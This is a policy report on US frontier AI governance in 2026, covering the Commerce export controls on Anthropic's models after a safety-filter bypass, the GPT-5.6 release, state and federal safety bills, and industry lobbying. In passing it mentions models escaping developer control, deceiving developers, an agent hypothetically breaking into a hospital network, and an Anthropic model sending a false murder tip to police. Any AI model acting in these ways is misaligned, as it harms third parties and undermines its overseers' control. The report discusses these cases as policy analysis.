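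Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the practical case for acting first, which is that officials can stop a possible export at once and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

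The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to annul the order. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled whether the order was lawful, so Commerce can use the same theory again without a ruling against it.

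### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but most of what the public knows about how that happened comes from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy reportedly also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

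The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. If these accounts are right, they help explain why Lutnick also barred Mythos 5, since a weakness in Fable's filters gave little reason to take it away from partners who were meant to have a less restricted model.

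On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, answered questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and did not mention Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told the committee there had been no interagency review of the letter and that the law did not require one. He would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. He denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model.

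When members asked Kessler whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, but Transformer found that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own account, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government's best testers thought the shutdown was necessary.

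Kessler explained that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences, but none of them has to approve an "is informed" letter. Those departments would normally have a say in granting Anthropic a licence, but Lutnick could quickly require it to apply for one because nobody outside his department had to agree.

The president's advisers kept competing after the shutdown. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring the models, while Ryan Baasch, an economic official, pushed for terms friendlier to the industry. Unnamed sources told Axios that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Lutnick benefited from the affair. His standing in the White House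 had reportedly been low, but one senior official said, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem."

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, but talks reached an impasse on 16 June.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Rozenshtein had warned that barring them might keep some of the researchers needed to fix the model from accessing it. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".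 A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often, and Anthropic passed those requests to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the official testers, and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that Lutnick did not specify which of these changes had persuaded him.

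With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. A bypass's rating would depend on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. No such scale existed when Bessent took Jassy's call, so officials had no agreed way to judge how alarming the report was.

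### Prudence or overreach

On the favourable reading, the government stopped a risky release when the developer would not. Anthropic had itself warned that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Amazon reported a weakness even though its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, which had a product to sell, judged the weakness tolerable. Officials used the one fast legal tool they had, and less than three weeks later the public had the model back with stronger filters. One official told Axios that the shutdown would give the government a few weeks to strengthen its own defences.

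How much this improved safety depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, also read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. If they are right, the new filter mostly blocks work that was never very dangerous, and the shutdown deprived defenders of a useful tool for at least two weeks. Officials also reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

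On the unfavourable reading, one official took a lawful product away from its users within hours, without publishing evidence or setting a standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just shut the product down. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its blacklisting of the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls, so some observers suspected that they were another punishment. The evidence for that is weaker than in the Pentagon case. Bessent and Wiles worked to restore the models, and Anthropic's main rival soon faced restrictions as well.

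The controls also worked against other parts of the president's programme. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that Trump had created a scheme in 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies. Those allies now had reason to wonder whether an American official might switch the systems off. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

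Even if much of the favourable reading is true, the procedure could still be bad. An emergency suspension cannot wait for a full hearing, but Lutnick could have told Anthropic what the threat was and set a date for the suspension to lapse unless he justified it. Instead, his letter kept the controls in force until he chose to write another letter.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before the controls on Anthropic had ended, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

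| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Form | Binding letter with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved partners |
| Time until general release or return | 19 days | 13 days |
| Part played by CAISI | Tested the safeguards, with little reported influence | Tested the model, with OpenAI's experts on hand |

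OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking in its safety framework, but it roughly matched an earlier version of Mythos on one hacking test. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is consistent with that rule, which is some evidence that the models' abilities mattered more to the administration than a grudge against Anthropic. Still, developers had to learn of the rule from an anonymous official quoted in the press.

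GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Axios's *Scoop* on GPT-5.6 (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release after CAISI's tests. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

OpenAI got the better treatment, since it had warning and kept some customers. But an informal request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion LegalTech could ask a judge to annul Lutnick's letter, while a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have struggled to find an official act to sue over. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the overall result "a backdoor licensing regime".

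*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the controls on Anthropic were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. The president's order of 2 June had made pre-release testing voluntary, and at the same hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

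## Congress, the states and the president over who makes the rules

No federal statute sets out what developers must do before they release a model, so Jeffrey Kessler had to use export law to warn them. Legislators have tried to create such duties since 2024. California's governor vetoed the first serious attempt, three states then passed milder laws, and Congress is still arguing over whether to copy, strengthen or override them.

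### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety protocol, protect the weights and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent that. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would check each developer every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the system.

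Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, and so did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. Meta lets anyone download and change some of its models, so it worried about being held responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should make such rules.

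The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. His concern was reasonable, since cheaper models tend to catch up with the leaders within months, but it was a reason to cover more models. The law he signed a year later kept the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

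### What the states passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which took a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener used the group's recommendations to amend another bill, SB 53. His office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called the result a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

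SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not specify what the framework must allow or forbid. A company can be fined for breaking its published rules, but it can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

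In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90%, and made the text similar to California's law. The state has opened registration for developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

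| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
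| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Fines shrank the most between SB 1047 and SB 53. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost it $100 million under SB 1047. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

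Illinois then required independent audits, one of the duties that Newsom had rejected and California had given up. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. A developer that ignores its auditor's advice may still release the model.

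### Whether Washington can override the states

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can preempt state rules by passing a statute. The statute can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress set a floor requiring developers to report accidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If the 15-day rule were a ceiling, New York would have to accept it.

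In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. Some Republican governors and senators objected that this would also block state laws protecting children and musicians, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but had to leave the provision out. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* records that the final defence bill included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

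President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Without a new statute from Congress, the task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

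In 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit against a Colorado law that requires companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law has little to do with catastrophic accidents, so a federal victory would not automatically endanger SB 53. The case could still make other states more cautious, because defending a law against the federal government costs money even if the state wins.

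Congress came closer to a bargain in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that offered national safety rules in return for limits on state ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish safety frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it had taken effect on 1 January 2027, it could have displaced New York's law the day that law came into force.

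The draft drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption did enough harm to make it worse than nothing overall.

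Steinhauser's test is good, but its result depends on when it is applied. The draft required outside audits, which no state law on frontier models required in June. Illinois changed that a month later. A federal ceiling that looks generous when Congress debates it can soon restrict the states, which cannot raise it.

In September, senators discussed a larger trade, in which new federal safety rules would come with an override of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The same week, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate instead for minimum federal rules that states could exceed. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also asked for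 mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards written by the government rather than by companies.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the seven-week gap between draft and bill as fast for Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but counted later modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer could not avoid the rules by stopping just short and finishing the work afterwards. The bill based the heavier duties on a company's AI development spending over three years. Under a revenue test like California's, a laboratory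 with billions from investors and few customers might avoid those duties.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival proposals have appeared. Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) announced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

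| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for releases | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |
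| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte is no longer formally on the bill | Schiff | Two Democrats and one Republican |

None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But omitting preemption may lose the support of Republicans who want one national rulebook. It was the main thing the earlier drafts offered them, and Obernolte's name is missing from the version without it. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

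SAFE AI goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before a public release, because a model can escape or misbehave while only the company's staff are using it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. If an agent broke into a hospital's network while looking for a faster way to finish a task, the hospital could seek compensation from the model's developer.

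The bill would also let CAISI require developers to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the resources they put into development. For example, CAISI might forbid a company from using more than four times as much computing for training as it had the year before. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Several developers say they would like to slow down if their rivals did too, and CAISI could use this power to make all American developers slow down together.

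Supporters of outside testers think government cannot keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that competing private verifiers would do better. But a developer would rather hire a lenient verifier than a strict one, so the government would need enough expertise to recognise bad verifiers and dismiss them. SAFE AI avoids this problem but needs many more public employees. Stationing five evaluators at each of six companies would take all of CAISI's roughly 30 staff.

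The bill's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have few of the standards and tests meant to guide that decision. Commerce also lacked most of those standards and tests when it shut down Fable 5 in June 2026.

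MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers might benefit, since a licensing statute would normally tell them what to submit and how to appeal. OpenAI had no set submission requirements or appeal process when officials approved GPT-5.6's first users one by one.

A federal statute could also weaken the government's power to intervene. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic had good reason to want firmer procedures after the events of June, but procedures that protect a company from arbitrary orders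 can also delay justified ones. A company drafting its own regulation has little incentive to balance those two risks well.

### Committees, leaders and the midterm election

A bill has to get through several bodies in Congress before it reaches the president. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Speaker of the House referred FRONTIER to two committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science, Space and Technology. A broader bill usually involves more committees. SAFE AI, for example, would probably go to the Judiciary Committee because of its liability rules. Each committee can delay a bill or demand changes, and a change that satisfies one may displease another.

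In 2026, however, the main obstacle came after the committee stage. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The majority party's leaders decide what the House votes on, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he signalled nothing would happen before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

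Senators proposed several ways to regulate AI but did not agree on one. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a federal programme to assess AI systems. The Republican John Kennedy proposed a compulsory "kill switch", a way for people to turn a model off, while the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, noted that senators expected none of these bills to advance. Most legislation needs votes from 60 of the 100 senators, so even a proposal with majority support can fail.

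Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm election. When they take over in January 2027, Johnson will lose the power to keep bills from a House vote. Any bill that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. None of the three bills is likely to pass in the few weeks left.

According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would use those last weeks to rush through their own bill. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was reportedly negotiating one possible bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though a deal seemed a long way off. Republicans could not have passed it without Democratic votes, because of the same 60-vote rule that blocks safety bills.

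Democrats will have to settle their own disagreements too. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation in October, and by custom her seniority would make her the committee's chair. Representative Ted Lieu has suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House. That would bring AI under one committee, but the older committees would have to give up some authority, which committees rarely do willingly.

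### The president's changing position

Even if both chambers of Congress agreed on a bill, they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to enact it. Trump has reason to sign a bill only if he prefers it to the status quo, and it is hard to tell from his public statements which federal law, if any, he would prefer.

On 14 September the president wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and complained that industry leaders were calling for regulation that could bankrupt them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his opposition. Within three weeks of his September statement, he had asked the companies to police themselves and created a task force to see that they did. In early November, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided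 they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects less to controlling AI than to being bound by a law. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December his task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The president can therefore demand much of what the bills contain from whichever companies he chooses, and withdraw the demand when he likes. A statute would require his officials to follow standards and would also bind the next president, so he may prefer the present arrangement to any of the three bills.

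Trump's position affects both whether he signs a bill and whether the Senate passes it, because Republican senators often follow him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.8 that the House passes a bill, 0.4 that 60 senators support it, and 0.4 that Trump signs it. If the three decisions were independent, the probability of the bill becoming law would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.13. If the Republican senators needed to reach 60 supported the bill exactly when Trump was willing to sign it, the probability would be 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Persuading Trump would then be worth far more than persuading any single senator, and his next reversal could defeat a bill that had looked certain to pass.

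### Patchwork or substitute

Supporters of preemption argue that having many legislatures write the rules makes them costly and inconsistent. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July version of FRONTIER, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Opponents of preemption answer that only state legislatures have passed any rules.

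Both arguments follow from the fact that a federal law needs several bodies to agree, while only one state has to act for developers to face a binding rule. If each of the 50 states independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing a frontier AI law, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 0.92, and the expected number of such laws would be 2.5. Three states have passed one.

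So far the three laws seem largely compatible, since no state forbids what another requires. A developer that discovers a serious incident on 1 March must generally report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March, and it can satisfy both by sending the same report on 4 March. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, in the United States and abroad, on publishing and implementing safety frameworks. The revenue threshold also exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. Even if all three laws together cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be at most 1 per cent of the revenue of any company they fully cover.

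The complaint has more force for AI law in general. A start-up that sells hiring software may face rules on discrimination, privacy and disclosure in many states, with no exemption for its size. The frontier laws are also similar partly by luck. Hochul chose to move New York's text towards California's, but the next governor need not do the same. If one state required a developer to publish details of a security flaw and another required it to keep them secret, one report could no longer satisfy both states.

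Apart from their cost, another objection to state laws is that they can affect people who have no vote on them. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules tend to apply everywhere. California's legislators may therefore decide what a company has to do before Texans can use its model. Congress represents voters in both states, which is a good argument for a federal law. It is a weak argument for removing state laws before a federal law exists, because everyone would then depend on rules that companies and presidents can change on their own.

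States have filled the gap on paper, but so far mostly through one law, California's SB 53, because New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. SB 53's main achievement is to let the state attorney general enforce the framework a developer publishes, but it does not guarantee that the framework is good. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

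SB 53 also covers fewer accidents than its term "critical safety incidents" might suggest. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police probably meets neither condition, so the 15-day deadline would not have applied to it. In September, more than eight months after the law took effect, the groups behind the letter to the Senate still complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

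The law's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak, the dismissed OpenAI researcher, when he talked to METR, because METR is a private organisation.

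## Industry money and access in AI policy

AI companies pay lobbyists to argue over bills like these, and their executives and investors help finance the campaigns of the legislators who vote on them. If that influence were strong enough, handing decisions to the government would change less than it seems, because the companies would still be making many of those decisions.

### What researchers have found

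For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European policy experts. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

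| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others, for example by arguing that rules would help China win | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research and supply the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
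| Status | Present their engineers and executives as the people who really understand AI | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored articles and co-host events with news outlets | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas George Stigler's theory emphasised strict rules that keep out new competitors. Only three experts discussed the danger of such strict rules, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

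The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place more than a year before the AI industry set up its first big election fund.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to federal agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses and about eight times as many research articles. This is good evidence against one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. But companies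 may put their effort elsewhere, such as into direct contact between executives and cabinet secretaries.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 kinds of industry influence in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. They make no claim about whether any of these changed a rule. Their results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles they chose for their coverage of regulatory capture, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 from Reuters. The study is therefore more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of how common they are.

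### What the companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

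Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. That is slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in six months. However, the filings do not break spending down by subject, and Meta also lobbies on matters such as children's use of social media.

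These sums are small for such large companies. Their lobbyists also disagree with each other, since some developers want more oversight and others want less.

### Two networks of election money

Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the November midterms. The centre campaigns for stricter limits on political money, and its total includes donations to non-profit groups that do not have to name their donors. Most of the publicly traceable spending came from super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

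Two super PAC networks dominate the AI industry's political spending. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

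Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used Federal Election Commission records to trace the money. Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because a network that receives money for other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

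Official records are also incomplete for the other side. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for a US House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, nearly four times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Stan reported these figures, which total slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge found in federal records.

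Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but its money alone can hardly explain his defeat, because his supporters outspent it by almost two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters rejected an author of an AI law but did not choose an opponent of such laws.

Even so, the campaign may have discouraged legislators in other states from sponsoring AI bills. They now know that a bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and they cannot count on $15 million of help. Election results would not show this effect, because the discouraged legislators would never introduce their bills. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

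The industry became more careful after June. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on one of these races was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's affiliates used to support Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Across the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

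Industry money has not secured the national set of AI rules that Leading the Future wanted. But blocking new federal rules is easier than passing them, so a group that mostly wants none may still succeed.

### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia got much of what it wanted more directly. The company designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, fearing they would help the Chinese armed forces and Chinese AI developers. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits, including the H20.

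In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president that July, and the administration reversed its decision. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Then in December Trump agreed to let vetted Chinese customers buy the H200. One think tank estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

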